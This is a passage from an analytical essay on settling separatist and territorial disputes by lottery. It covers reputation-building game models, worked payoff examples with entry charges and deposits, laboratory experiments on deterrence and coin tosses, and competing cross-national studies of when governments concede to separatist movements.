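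Keeping the terms secret may not help. *Reputational Spillovers* (Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser, 2026) models a central player in two disputes at once, such as a government with two groups of creditors. In each dispute, both sides wait for the other to yield, and the side that yields gets the smaller share. The central player either never yields to anyone or is willing to yield in both disputes. If it yields to one opponent, the other learns that it is willing to yield, so after the opening moment the central player yields to both at the same time or to neither.

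In one version of the model, the second opponent sees that the first dispute has ended but not who gave way. This news is still informative, because a player that never yields can reach an agreement only if its opponent yields. The news can lead the central player to give way at once in the remaining dispute. By the same logic, a government that drew lots in secret would damage its reputation once observers learned that it had settled, provided they thought a committed government would not have done so.

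Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser also find that the central player never gains from having its disputes linked in this way. It can lose if one opponent starts with a stronger reputation than its own, and the weaker opponent may then do better than it would if the disputes were separate. A reputation that covers every dispute can therefore hurt a defender, which gives it a reason to keep its disputes separate where it can.

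### Charging for a draw

The payoff effect arises because a draw spares the challenger the cost of a war. The defender could restore that cost by charging for the draw. With a charge of 40, a draw is worth 30 − 40 = −10 to the challenger, the same as a war. Nobody comes forward, and the defender keeps all five stakes, worth 500, without fighting even the first challenger. Any charge above 30 deters every challenger.

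Work on threats and bargaining uses a similar device. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (2026) deals with agreements to replace a harmful game with a milder one that has the same structure, so that both players gain however they would have played the original. It shows that more such agreements are possible if the players can also commit to destroying some of their own payoff. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) describes a related method, in which a substitute threat costs the threatener as much as the real one but does not harm the target. An entry charge likewise keeps the challenger's loss but removes the defender's. However, it makes both sides better off only compared with war. A challenger that would otherwise have had a free draw is worse off by the full amount of the charge.

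Charging for a draw deters only challengers that would lose on average by going to war, and the certainty of war would deter them too. A challenger with a war cost of 20 gains 10 on average from a war, so it will fight rather than pay more than 20 for a draw, and no charge will keep it out.

A fee can still compensate the defender for the remaining challengers. If the defender charges them 20 each and keeps the money, it ends each dispute with 90, so five disputes leave it with 450, compared with 250 from five wars. If the money goes to a third party, five disputes leave the defender with 350, the same as with free draws.

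When the defender cannot tell the challengers apart, it must choose between these uses. Suppose three of the five have a war cost of 40 and two have a war cost of 20. A charge of 35 keeps the first three away and drives the other two to war, which leaves the defender with 400. A charge of 20 brings in all five and leaves the defender with 450 if it keeps the money, but 350 if it does not.

Enforcing the charge is a harder problem. When a challenger refuses to pay, the defender can fight, which is worth 50, or allow a free draw, which is worth 70. A challenger that foresees the defender will choose the free draw will not pay. The defender therefore still needs a reputation, but now for refusing free draws rather than all draws. A neutral body or software could hold the payments and run the draw only for challengers that had paid, but this would work only if the defender could not arrange a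 free draw elsewhere.

Charges can also protect defenders that deserve to lose. Lee and Liu (2008) warn in *Reputation in Repeated Settlement Bargaining*, an early version of their model, that reforms meant to curb frivolous lawsuits by raising claimants' costs may help a bad defendant build an unjust reputation. In the firm example above, if going to court costs claimants 20 instead of 10, they will settle for the low sum once they are 50 percent sure that the firm is good, instead of 75 percent. A bad firm then needs fewer lucky verdicts to persuade them to settle.

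### Worse odds and limits on who may ask

The defender could also offer challengers a smaller chance of winning. Challengers would still come as long as they lose nothing by asking, since even a 1 percent chance is worth something, but the defender would lose less to each one. At odds of 5 percent, five draws leave the defender with 475 on average, which is better than fighting one challenger and deterring four. The two policies break even at odds of 10 percent with five challengers and 5 percent with ten.

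A challenger with a war cost of 20 would reject a lottery with odds below 10 percent, because war is worth 10 to it. The table compares the options for the two kinds of challenger, assuming that the defender keeps any charge and that a challenger accepts the lottery when it is worth as much as war.

| Defender's policy | Defender's total if challengers' war cost is 40 | Defender's total if it is 20 |
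| --- | --- | --- |
| Free draws at 30 percent | 350 | 350 |
| Fight everyone who comes forward, starting with the first | 450 | 250 |
| Draws at 30 percent with a charge of 20 | 450 | 450 |
| Draws at 30 percent with a charge of 35 | 500 | 250 |
| Free draws at 10 percent | 450 | 450 |

Holding a challenger to long odds takes as much firmness as imposing a charge. The defender would rather accept any odds up to 50 percent than fight, and a challenger that knows this will press for better odds than 10 percent. A group that thinks it has a right to the territory might also see long odds as an insult.

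Unequal odds are easier to defend when they follow a principle that people accept. Samaha (2009), in *Randomization in Adjudication*, cites an 1832 land lottery in Georgia that doubled the chances of veterans, orphans and heads of families, among others. The land had belonged to Native Americans, who had no say in how the state gave it away, so the example also shows that a lottery that is orderly for its participants can still be unjust to the people it excludes.

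A third remedy is to limit who may ask for a draw. Samaha observes that someone must always decide who belongs in a lottery before it is held, and that even an egalitarian must do so on grounds such as merit or need. In the example, if only one of the five challengers may ask for a draw and the other four stay out, the defender gets 470. If two may ask, it gets 440, slightly less than it gets by fighting the first challenger and deterring the rest.

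The rule works best if it rests on a fact that challengers cannot change, such as the Baltic republics' earlier independence. Holding a lottery for one group then does little to encourage groups that plainly fail the test. But if such a group mounts a challenge anyway, the defender again prefers a lottery to a war. It must either refuse the lottery despite that preference or persuade an outside body to apply the rule on its behalf.

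### Honouring a lost draw

All of these calculations assume that the loser accepts the result, which Powell doubted. *Stall Wars* (Spaniel, Bils and Judd 2020) adds a reason why a loser that holds the territory might refuse. War takes time, and the side that holds the territory benefits from it until the war ends. The Tamil Tigers eventually lost in Sri Lanka, but for more than two decades they ran a state with its own courts and bank. A government that lost the lottery could likewise keep the province for years by fighting.

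Later disputes can make the defender more or less trustworthy, depending on the challengers' war cost. A defender that has just lost a draw gets nothing from that stake by complying and 50 by going to war. If it breaks its word, later challengers will not trust its offers of a draw. When their war cost is 20, they fight instead, and the defender loses 20 on each of them compared with a draw. With three or more still to come, it does better to comply, but only if it is unsure which challenger is the last. Otherwise the last challenger would expect it to cheat, and so would each one before. When their war cost is 40, later challengers stay away, so the defender gains by cheating.

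The challengers have no later disputes, so they have no reputation to protect. One with a war cost of 40 would accept a losing draw, because war is worth less than nothing to it. One with a war cost of 20 would fight after losing the draw, because war is worth 10 to it. A deposit of more than 10, forfeited if the challenger breaks the agreement, would prevent that. The deposit could be smaller than an entry charge, and a loser that kept the agreement would get it back.

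### Whether drawing lots rewards weak claims

Lawyers also object that lotteries attract people with bad cases. *The Judging Game* (Katz and Sandroni, 2025) starts from the tendency of clear cases to settle out of court. The cases that reach a judge are then so evenly balanced that the judge might as well toss a coin. But if litigants learn that judges rule at random, they will bring clear cases too, hoping to win the toss (Kellogg Insight, *Is It a Coin Flip or Is It Justice?*, 2025). Judges then have a reason to be attentive again. In the model's equilibrium, judges are somewhat attentive, and both clear and balanced cases come to court.

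In the example with five challengers, this objection applies mainly to a lottery that offers everyone the same odds. A challenger with a 5 percent chance of winning a war would expect to lose 35 by fighting, but a lottery that gave every challenger a 30 percent chance would be worth 30 to it. If the odds matched its chance in a war, the lottery would be worth only 5. But matching the odds to military strength does nothing for justice, because it gives a strong group with a poor claim a better chance than a weak group with a good claim.

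The nuisance suit is a close legal parallel. In *A Model in Which Suits Are Brought for Their Nuisance Value*, Rosenberg and Shavell (1985) show how a plaintiff unwilling to go to trial can still obtain a settlement. Filing a claim is cheap, and a defendant who neither settles nor pays for a defence loses by default. The defendant therefore does better to pay the plaintiff something to drop the claim, even if both sides know that the case is weak. A challenger who values war at minus 10 and a draw at 30 is in a similar position.

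Territorial disputes differ in that a government can ignore a demand for independence without losing the territory by default. This favours the defender, because the challenger has to act to get anything. The nuisance problem is serious only if the challenger has already committed itself to fighting, or if the government cannot tell whether it would.

Rasmusen (1998) describes a nuisance suit with a filing cost, a probability of winning and an offer to settle. An entry charge corresponds to the filing cost, but strong and weak claimants pay the same. In *Lottery Lawsuits, For Small Harm Law*, the economist Robin Hanson proposes a more selective scheme for claims too small to justify a trial. Someone who sues for $100 without a plausible case would, on average, pay $100 instead of gaining it.

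A deposit that the defender keeps only if the challenger loses the draw would have a similar effect. The table compares a deposit of 50 with a flat charge of 35, for draws that give each challenger the same chance of winning as a war would.

| Challenger's chance of winning | Value of draw with flat charge of 35 | Value of draw with deposit of 50 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 percent | −25 | −35 |
| 30 percent | −5 | −5 |
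| 60 percent | 25 | 40 |

Both keep the middle challenger away if its war cost is 40, but the deposit is harder on a challenger with a weak claim and easier on one with a strong claim. The deposit still deters a challenger only if war is not worthwhile either. If the middle challenger's war cost is 20, war is worth 10 to it and the draw is worth minus 5, so it will fight.

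## Laboratory experiments on deterrence and on coin flips

Economists and political scientists have tested the chain-store model by paying people to play it in front of an audience of later challengers, but these experiments include no lottery. Other experimenters have let two people toss a coin for a prize that they would otherwise fight over, with no later challengers watching.

### Four challengers or eight

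Tingley and Walter recruited participants at Princeton University and had each defender face either four or eight challengers in turn. Each defender had a one-in-three chance of being committed. Defenders knew whether they were committed, but challengers knew only the odds. Before deciding, each challenger saw how the defender had responded to every earlier challenge. The instructions called the two sides "first movers" and "second movers" to avoid suggesting how anyone ought to behave.

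An uncommitted defender earned 300 points if a challenger stayed out, 160 if it conceded and 70 if it fought. Fighting therefore earned it 90 points less than conceding, and deterring a later challenger earned it 140 more. The stakes were small, since 4,000 points were worth $2 and a fight cost less than five cents.

In a separate control with only one challenger, uncommitted defenders fought just 8 percent of the time. Few participants, therefore, fought for the sake of fighting. When later challengers were watching, uncommitted defenders fought far more often, but not in the pattern Kreps and Wilson's model predicts.

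According to the model, an uncommitted defender facing eight challengers should always fight the first three, while one facing four should sometimes concede from the start. But most uncommitted defenders in both games conceded to the first challenger, and those facing eight fought it 24 percentage points less often than those facing four. Defenders fought more often against the second and third challengers, and many kept fighting until the second-to-last, well after the model predicts they would concede more and more often.

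Doubling the number of challengers therefore did not increase early fighting, although it gave defenders more to gain from deterrence.

In the four-challenger game, more than 80 percent of first challengers came forward, compared with a predicted 36 percent. That prediction looks too low for a first challenger. In Kreps and Wilson's equilibrium, 36 percent is the rate for a challenger who has just seen a fight and so stays out with probability x/v, which is 90/140 or 64 percent here. A first challenger, who has seen no fight, should come forward if the prior belief of one third is below r⁴, the cutoff with four challengers left. Tingley and Walter's other predictions imply that it is. In those predictions, uncommitted defenders start to mix fights and concessions when five challengers are left, and a defender does that only if the belief is below the next challenger's cutoff. On this reading,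 first challengers in the four-challenger game behaved roughly as the model predicts. The clear departure was in the eight-challenger game, where the first three challengers should have stayed out but the first came forward about as often as in the four-challenger game.

Deterrence eventually worked. Entry against defenders who had not conceded fell over the second and third rounds and then levelled off. Challengers who had seen the defender concede were significantly more likely to enter.

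In both games, defenders who fought the first challenger earned less in that round and more in later ones. This doesn't show how much the first fight itself was worth, because defenders who conceded early also tended to keep conceding. The challengers' reactions are better evidence, since challengers knew nothing about a defender except its record.

### Defenders who never bluffed

Nearly half the defenders never tried to build a reputation. When asked afterwards for advice to future players, one wrote, "Pick whatever option gives you 160 every time." These participants seem to have considered only the current round, while others fought almost every time.

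Each participant played the whole series four times, and uncommitted defenders learned to fight early challengers more often. But by the fourth series, those with eight challengers still conceded to the first about half the time.

Participants learned less about the later rounds, perhaps because a pointless fight near the end cost little and was hard to recognise as a mistake. Some may also have disliked looking weak. One participant advised conceding only in the last round, when "no one's going to see the results of your action".

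If half of all uncommitted defenders concede immediately, the first challenger has good reason to go ahead. Milgrom and Roberts had allowed for this by assuming that challengers see a small chance that the defender always concedes. At Princeton, this would have been true of a large share of defenders.

Tingley and Walter suggest fairness as a second motive. A challenger that stayed out earned 95 points while the defender earned 300, and some challengers complained that the game favoured defenders. A separatist group that resents the status quo might also challenge a government when the expected gain alone would not justify doing so.

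### Beliefs that participants bring with them

An earlier test of the theory dealt with a reputation for honesty. In *Experimental Tests of a Sequential Equilibrium Reputation Model*, Camerer and Weigelt (1988) had lenders decide whether to trust a borrower over eight rounds. Most borrowers would gain by keeping the money in any single round, but a few had payoffs that made them prefer to repay. In theory, the borrowers tempted to keep the money should repay at first and default more often towards the end.

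After many repetitions, participants played roughly this way, though borrowers repaid more often and for longer than predicted. Camerer and Weigelt could explain the difference by supposing that lenders put a 17 percent chance on a borrower being honest, on top of the chance the experimenters had announced. They called this a "homemade" prior.

Neral and Ochs (1992), in *The Sequential Equilibrium Theory of Reputation Building*, got similar results with the same payoffs. But when they changed the borrowers' payoffs, behaviour shifted in the opposite direction from the one the theory predicts, and homemade priors could not explain the shift. The theory may therefore describe the general pattern of reputation building without predicting how it responds to incentives. Tingley and Walter's comparison of four and eight challengers also supports this interpretation.

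Jung, Kagel and Levin (1994), in *On the Existence of Predatory Pricing*, ran the eight-challenger game from which Tingley and Walter took their payoffs. Uncommitted defenders often fought all of the early challengers, even in sessions where the experimenters included no committed defenders. Selten's argument implies that nobody should fight in those sessions.

Even a small homemade prior would explain it, and such a belief would have some basis. In Tingley and Walter's one-round control, uncommitted defenders chose to fight 8 percent of the time, although they gained nothing by it.

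The two experiments seem to disagree about how often defenders fight early on, but Tingley and Walter note that their defenders who faced eight challengers behaved much like the inexperienced defenders in the earlier study. The low rate of early fighting at Princeton may partly reflect a lack of practice.

Experiments with more realistic markets have had less consistent results. Bruttel and Glöckner (2017) describe one that found no price wars, even under very favourable conditions, and one by Harrison in 1988 that did. Goeree and Gomez could not replicate Harrison's result with the same design but could with a simpler one. Bruttel and Glöckner call the design used by Jung and colleagues "very stylized" by comparison.

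Duman's *Does Informational Equivalence Preserve Strategic Behavior?* (2020) tested Trockel's version of the game, in which the defender picks its reply in advance. Each additional aggressive choice that challengers had seen lowered their odds of entering by about a fifth. Doubling what an aggressive defender earned when a challenger stayed out made defenders more aggressive, but it did not significantly reduce entry. Challengers apparently paid more attention to the defender's record than to its incentives.

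*Deterrence, Reputations, and Competitive Cognition* reports that in a market simulation with business students, a reputation deterred attacks only when the potential attacker regarded the defender as a minor competitor.

Bolton, Ockenfels and Ebeling (2011), in *Information value and externalities in reputation building*, found that a single long-run opponent challenged significantly more often than strangers did, although Kreps and Wilson's model predicts no difference if the challengers' payoffs are known. A likely reason is that a long-run challenger can use what it learns from a test, whereas what a stranger learns at its own risk helps only later challengers.

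### Tossing a coin for an indivisible prize

Kimbrough, Sheremeta and Shields (2014), in *When Parity Promotes Peace*, studied two parties who could settle a dispute over a prize of 100 francs, the experiment's currency, by tossing a fair coin. If both agreed to the toss, the result was binding. If either refused, they fought. Each side then chose how much to spend and lost that money whether it won or not. Its chance of winning depended on its spending multiplied by its strength.

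In equilibrium both sides spend the same amount. A side that wins with probability p spends 100p(1 − p), so a fight is worth 100p² to it on average. The toss is worth 50. The stronger side should therefore accept the toss only if its chance of winning a fight is below about 71 percent, and the weaker side should always accept.

The experiment had 180 student participants. In some pairs, one side was one and a half times as strong as the other, so it had a 60 percent chance of winning and a fight was worth 36 to it. In other pairs, the stronger side was four times as strong, so it had an 80 percent chance and a fight was worth 64 to it. The nearly equal pairs should always have tossed the coin, and the unequal pairs should always have fought. Participants played 15 rounds with one partner, then switched roles and played 15 more with another. Kimbrough and colleagues also ran groups without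 a coin.

| | Nearly equal pairs | Unequal pairs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Predicted rate of fighting with the coin | 0% | 100% |
| Actual rate of fighting with the coin | 40% | 63% |
| Stronger side refused the toss | 33% | 60% |
| Weaker side refused the toss | 13% | 6% |
| Pair's average earnings with the coin | 75.8 | 76.1 |
| Pair's average earnings without it | 44.9 | 54.8 |

Unequal pairs fought more often than nearly equal pairs, as predicted. But they still avoided more than a third of their fights, even though the stronger side was expected to refuse every coin toss. The coin raised the earnings of unequal pairs by 39 percent and those of nearly equal pairs by 69 percent.

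Kimbrough and colleagues doubt that generosity explains this. A dislike of unequal outcomes would make the stronger side accept more coin tosses in both kinds of pair, but nearly equal pairs fought more than predicted. Mistakes are a better explanation, because when the predicted rate is 0 or 100 percent, they can move the average in only one direction. The incentives were also weak. In an unequal pair, the stronger side expected to gain 14 francs (56 cents) by refusing, and only 4 of the 30 rounds counted for payment.

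Fights were also less profitable than the theory predicts, because both sides overspent. In the unequal groups without a coin, the stronger side earned 55 francs on average, only 5 more than a toss would have given it. In fights that followed a refused toss, it earned about 62, which was also more than it would have received from the toss.

The stronger side in unequal pairs refused the coin flip more often as the rounds went on, so some of the peace that the coin flip brought to these pairs might disappear with experience.

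The result applies to a fair coin, whereas Powell's lottery uses each side's odds of winning a war. At odds of 80 to 20, a draw would be worth 80 to the stronger side and 20 to the weaker, while fighting would be worth 64 and 4. A strong government's refusal to toss a fair coin is not evidence that it would refuse a draw at better odds.

### What accepting a toss reveals

No third party saw who accepted these tosses, but the acceptance rates show what an observer could have learned. In these unequal pairs, the stronger side accepted 40 percent of the time and the weaker side 94 percent. An observer who knew that a pair was unequal, but not which side was stronger, would start by giving each side a 50 percent chance of being the stronger one. After seeing one side accept, the observer should lower that side's chance to 0.40/(0.40 + 0.94), or 30 percent.

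In nearly equal pairs, the acceptance rates were 67 and 87 percent, and the same calculation gives 44 percent. Accepting a toss revealed much less about strength when its odds were close to those of a fight. A defender worried about the information effect might therefore benefit from insisting on odds that match its chances in a war.

This inference is tentative because strength is not resolve. If there had been an audience, the stronger players might also have refused more often, which would have made an acceptance more revealing.

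### When the loser can still fight

Powell worried mainly that the loser of a draw would not honour it. Kimbrough, Rubin and colleagues (2013), in *Commitment Problems in Conflict Resolution*, tested this by letting either side reject the result of a coin toss and fight. The two sides were equally strong, and a fight was worth 25 francs to each. A loser who cared only about money in that round would always fight, since accepting the result left them with nothing.

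The 198 participants kept the same partner for 30 rounds. In one version the computer tossed the coin automatically. In the other two the coin was tossed only if both sides asked for it, which was free in one version and cost each side 5 francs in the other. The table leaves out the first four rounds and the last one, when behaviour was less stable.

| | Pair tossed the coin | Loser accepted the result | Pair avoided a fight |
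| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Automatic toss | 100% | 58% | 54% |
| Optional free toss | 71% | 61% | 41% |
| Optional toss at 5 francs each | 26% | 78% | 20% |

Losers accepted more than half of the coin-flip results even though nobody could force them to. But they would meet the same partner again, and over 30 rounds the wins and losses would roughly even out. A region that loses a single draw for independence cannot expect to win the next one, so acceptance would probably be lower in territorial disputes.

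Losers who had paid five cents for the coin toss were more likely to accept the result, probably because paying signalled a willingness to cooperate and kept out people who did not intend to comply. But even this small charge put off most pairs, and fighting was more common overall.

In the version that charged for coin tosses, five pairs never tossed in the rounds studied, yet each pair together earned more than 90 francs per round, more than they would have earned by paying for a toss every time. They must have spent very little on their fights. When two equally strong sides each spend the same tiny amount, the fight is in effect a lottery that costs them almost nothing.

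### An experiment with a lottery and an audience

A combined experiment could keep Tingley and Walter's payoffs and give the defender a third reply, a binding coin toss. Both sides would get the payoffs for the challenger staying out if the defender won the toss, and the payoffs for a concession if it lost. An uncommitted defender would get 230 points on average from the toss, halfway between 300 and 160.

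This would change the incentive to bluff. Fighting would leave an uncommitted defender 160 points worse off than a toss, and each challenger it deterred would leave it only 70 points better off. Suppose the defender fought the first challenger and accepted a toss with any later ones who still came forward. With four challengers, it would come out ahead only if all three later ones stayed away. With eight, deterring three of the remaining seven would be enough. In the original game, deterring one is enough in either case. The experimenters would have to set a committed defender's payoffs so that it, too, preferred a toss to a fight in a single dispute. Otherwise it would have a reason other than reputation to refuse the toss.

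To separate the payoff effect from the information effect, some groups could have the toss available in every round and others only in the first. In addition, the computer could sometimes impose a toss on the first pair and tell the next challenger that the defender had no choice. The second challenger would then be in one of four situations:

| | Toss still available | Toss no longer available |
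| --- | --- | --- |
| Defender chose the first toss | Payoff and information effects | Information effect only |
| Computer imposed the first toss | Payoff effect only | Neither effect |

The experimenters would compare how often second challengers chose to challenge in each situation. The difference between the two rows would give the information effect, and the difference between the two columns would give the payoff effect. Second challengers are the best group to compare because they have seen only one reply. The experimenters could also pay them for accurate guesses about whether the defender is committed, which would show directly whether people take an accepted toss as a sign of weakness.

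The earlier experiments also suggest that participants should play the series many times, because defenders learn slowly, and that each round should be worth more than a few cents. Each challenger should be a stranger to the defender, since opponents who meet repeatedly behave differently. Half of the groups could use a fair coin and the other half a lottery with the same odds as a fight, to test whether matching the odds protects the defender's reputation.

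If second challengers came forward more often after the defender chose a coin toss than after one was imposed, agreeing to a lottery would itself be damaging, and charging for later draws could not fully repair the damage. If their decision to come forward depended only on whether a toss was still available, an enforceable charge or a limit on who may ask for a toss would solve most of the problem.

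## Cross-national data on when governments concede to separatists

If governments refuse concessions to protect a reputation for resolve, those with many potential challengers should concede less than those with few, because they have more demands to deter. Researchers cannot randomly assign separatist movements to governments, so they compare countries. Two teams that did this reached opposite conclusions.

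### Walter's comparison of 86 movements

In her 2006 article, *Building Reputation*, Walter used a list of separatist movements active between 1956 and 2002. She scored each movement by the most the government ever conceded to it: 0 for nothing; 1 for reforms that did not involve territory, such as language rights or a share in the central government; 2 for territorial autonomy; and 3 for independence. She measured potential future challengers by counting the ethnic groups in each country, since any of them might later make a demand.

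Her main model covers 86 movements in 51 countries and controls for the value of the disputed land, the strength of the two sides, the level of democracy and the length of the dispute. The coefficient on the number of ethnic groups is −0.10, with a standard error of 0.05, which is just statistically significant. A movement with an even chance of getting autonomy or more would have a 31 percent chance in an otherwise identical country with five more ethnic groups, and a 16 percent chance in one with ten more.

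Walter also expected governments to concede less when potential challengers occupied more valuable land. The results supported this for the land's strategic value and for the share of the population living on it, but not for its economic or psychological value.

### Movements missing from the list

In *SDM*, Sambanis, Germann and Schädel (2018) retested the argument with a new dataset of self-determination movements. They found 464 organised movements demanding substantially more self-rule for an ethnic or regional group, in 120 countries between 1945 and 2012. About 450 fall within Walter's period, more than five times the number in her main model.

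The movements missing from Walter's data are mostly peaceful. According to Sambanis, Germann and Schädel's supplement to the article (2017), 63 percent of the movements in Walter's model involved violence at some point, compared with 30 percent of those in theirs. Her model includes 17 European movements, while theirs includes 126. Walter took her list from a conflict research centre at the University of Maryland, which was far more likely to include a movement if it had turned violent.

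This could distort the results, because governments treat peaceful movements somewhat differently. In the new data, movements with no violent past received a concession in 9.6 percent of the years they were active, compared with 6.8 percent for movements with a violent past. National income made a bigger difference, with a rate of 12.8 percent in rich countries and 4.8 percent in poor ones. These figures don't show whether the gaps in Walter's list raised or lowered her estimate.

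### What counts as a concession

Sambanis and colleagues then studied a random sample of 106 movements in detail and recorded every concession they could find. Walter had also scored 51 of these movements. The two teams disagree about most of them:

| Highest concession to the 51 shared movements | Walter | Sambanis and colleagues | Sambanis and colleagues, stricter rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
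| None | 59% | 4% | 16% |
| Autonomy | 27% | 73% | 43% |

The stricter rule counts only concessions that the government carried out almost in full, and counts autonomy only if it involved a major transfer of power. Sambanis and colleagues added this rule in case Walter had used a narrower definition than theirs. The gap remains wide under the stricter rule, so they attribute most of the gap to errors in her data.

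Some of the disputed cases look like errors. Walter recorded no concession to the Nagas in north-east India, although India gave them their own state, Nagaland, in 1963, and none to the Tripuris, who got theirs in 1972. A state within India is not independent, but it clearly has territorial autonomy.

The Chechen case is harder to score because Russia was willing to concede autonomy but would not consider independence, and a single score for the whole dispute cannot record both facts. Walter held that Russia conceded nothing to the Chechens. Sambanis and colleagues point to the Federal Treaty of 1992, which promised wide autonomy to Russia's ethnic republics, including Chechnya. They also cite Yeltsin's offer in 1997, after the first war, to share power with Chechnya if it rejoined Russia, which the Chechens turned down. They accept that Moscow's refusal to consider independence may fit the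 reputational argument.

Other scores depend on judgement too. Eritrea became independent after rebels overthrew the Ethiopian ruler Mengistu in 1991. Walter scored this as no concession, while Sambanis and colleagues scored it as independence. Independence describes the outcome better, but the government that had fought the Eritreans did not choose it. Sambanis and colleagues also count Indonesia's decentralisation reforms of 1999 as concessions to the Acehnese and the Papuans. Those reforms went well beyond the two provinces, and a government that gives every region more power at once has less reason to worry that one region's gain will encourage others to ask for the same.

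### The result after recoding

The table shows how the coefficient on the number of ethnic groups changes with the data. A negative coefficient means that governments of countries with more ethnic groups concede less.

| Data | Movements | Coefficient (standard error) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Walter's original model | 86 | −0.10 (0.05) |
| Without India | 78 | −0.05 (0.06) |
| With 35 movements rescored | 86 | −0.04 (0.04) |
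| With 35 movements rescored, stricter rule | 86 | −0.01 (0.04) |
| New sample | 101 | 0.02 (0.03) |
| New sample, stricter rule | 101 | 0.08 (0.03) |

India strongly affects Walter's estimate because it has 18 ethnic groups by her count, more than any other country in her data, and supplies eight of her 86 movements. She scored several of those eight as receiving nothing when they had received a good deal. Without India, the estimate is half as large and no longer significant. The full-sample estimate also falls just short of significance at the usual 5 percent level if the standard errors allow for similarities between movements in the same country.

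The rescored models are weaker evidence against Walter than they first appear. Only 35 of the 51 shared movements had enough data to be included, so the models combine 35 scores from one team with 51 from the other. Two movements that received the same treatment could have different scores depending on which team assessed them, which tends to make real relationships harder to detect. The effect of democracy, which was strong in Walter's model, also nearly disappears. An estimate of −0.04 with a standard error of 0.04 is compatible with a true value of −0.10.

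The new sample avoids this problem because one team scored every movement in it. The estimates from this sample are zero or positive, and an effect as large as Walter's is very unlikely. Sambanis and colleagues also analysed the sample year by year, with 3,347 observations, and again found small positive coefficients. They found no negative coefficient when they counted only autonomy and independence as concessions.

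The choice of which groups to count affects Walter's results more than those of Sambanis and colleagues. When they checked her data, the negative effect she found survived if they counted only politically active groups or only groups with a separatist movement, but disappeared with three broader counts. They distrust the narrower counts because a government that concedes nothing may provoke more groups into organising, which would produce the same pattern without any concern for reputation. But politically active groups are the most likely to make a demand, so they are arguably closer to the groups the theory is about. In the new sample, none of these counts had a significant negative effect, and many had a significant positive one.

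Walter does not appear to have published a reply. Bormann and Savun responded to recent criticism of her argument by specifying more narrowly when it should apply.

Sambanis and colleagues think reputational motives could still matter despite their result. They suspect that these motives depend on circumstances that a count of ethnic groups leaves out. A government may lack the means to fight everyone, as in Treisman's models. Beating a weak group may do little to deter a strong one. Democracies and federations may not feel threatened by a peaceful request for more autonomy. Concessions on language or religion may have no bearing on how a government would respond to a demand for territory.

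The new data count against the idea, built into Kreps and Wilson's model, that a single concession destroys a reputation. About 80 percent of movements received at least one concession, and the 106 movements in the detailed sample received 303 in total. Governments would hardly concede this often if they believed that any concession would lead every other group to make demands.

### Regions with a status of their own

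One of the omitted circumstances is a region's legal status. Griffiths (2017), in *Who Counts?*, accepts that governments fear setting a precedent, but argues that they fear it only where other regions see themselves as similar to the one seeking independence. In Griffiths's view, this explains why Russia fought to keep Chechnya, which had little economic value, while the Czechs let valuable Slovakia go. A government with many restless regions can let one leave if it can point to a difference that the others recognise, and that difference nearly always follows administrative lines.

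Griffiths contrasts Scotland with Catalonia. The British government allowed a Scottish referendum in 2014 because it did not expect the demand to spread through the English countryside. Spain has less freedom to concede because there is no clear distinction between Catalonia and the Basque Country. The contrast is slightly overstated, since Wales, which has its own parliament, resembles Scotland more closely than rural England does. But Griffiths is right that a concession to one region need not set a precedent for a different kind of region. Sambanis and colleagues likewise argue that independence for Puerto Rico, an unincorporated territory of the United States, would not necessarily set a precedent for Texas.

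*Between Dissolution and Blood* (2015), Griffiths's earlier study of movements from 1816 to 2011, adds that large states sometimes release a whole category of regions without a contest and refuse to release the next. The end of the Soviet Union fits this pattern, since the union republics became independent while Chechnya, which had a lower rank, did not. The study also argues that movements whose territory matches no administrative unit are the least likely to gain independence.

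If Griffiths is right, a government could offer a lottery to a region with a unique status at little risk to its reputation elsewhere. This is like limiting who may ask for a draw, except that the law already sets the limit. But Griffiths notes that a long conflict can also make a region seem different, which would give other groups a reason to keep fighting until they too looked like special cases.

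In *Secession and Security*, Butt (2017) objects that the theory fits colonial empires better than modern states. France governed Algeria differently from West Africa, but most countries today divide their territory into provinces or states of a single type. Data that start in 1816 and include decolonisation may therefore exaggerate how often a unique status is available. The Soviet Union and the United Kingdom are important exceptions.

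### Foreign rivals

Butt's own explanation is based on the risk of future war and has little to do with other domestic groups. A group that secedes takes land, people and resources with it, which weakens the old state against its foreign rivals, and the new state may become a rival too. A government that expects a future war therefore prefers to fight now, while it still has the advantage. It expects such a war if the group's identity differs deeply from that of the rest of the state, or if the region has a history of armed conflict. The amount of violence it then uses depends on how much foreign support the separatists receive.

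This could explain why a state treats some separatist movements more harshly than others, which a count of its ethnic groups cannot. Butt identifies 163 separatist movements after 1946, of which 136 arose in states that faced more than one. Of these 33 states, 19 used violence on some occasions and not on others. India treated separatists in Kashmir more harshly than those in Assam during the same years, although its number of ethnic groups was the same in both cases. Pakistan killed people on a vast scale in Bengal in 1971 and fought a more limited war in Balochistan soon afterwards.

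The variation within countries is a serious objection to Walter's measure but a weaker one to the models behind her argument. In Kreps and Wilson's equilibrium, the same defender may fight one challenger and concede to the next, and a defender has more reason to fight challengers whose defeat would impress others.

Butt also argues that reputation cannot explain violence in states with only two main groups, such as Sri Lanka and Israel, because no other group is watching. However, a single group can make repeated demands, which in Kreps and Wilson's model can be reason enough to build a reputation.

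Butt relies on detailed histories of government decisions, which can provide better evidence of motive than a regression. Most of the 33 most intense separatist wars on Butt's list had some foreign involvement, but a brutal war may attract foreign backers as well as result from their support.

A government worried about precedent could restrict who may request a lottery or charge a fee for one. Neither measure would reassure a government that feared a hostile neighbour, because it would still face that neighbour if it lost the draw. Butt proposes that outside powers guarantee the security of a state facing separatists and restrain its rivals from supporting them. Such guarantees might make even an unlimited risk of losing the territory easier to accept.

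Both theories predict the peaceful division of Czechoslovakia, so the case does not help to choose between them. Walter's argument predicts a concession because no third group was waiting to make its own demands, and Butt's predicts one because neither side expected a war. Syracuse University's *Secession in the US* (2025) cites the division as an example of the conditions behind almost every peaceful secession: a distinct and regionally concentrated nation, clear internal borders and a special administrative status.

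### Divided movements

Governments may also respond to divisions within the movement. Cunningham (2011), in *Divide and Conquer or Divide and Concede*, found that divided movements received concessions at a much higher rate than united ones, and that the rate rose with the degree of division. However, concessions to united movements seemed to work better at ending the dispute. Cunningham concludes that governments use concessions both to settle disputes and as moves in a continuing negotiation.

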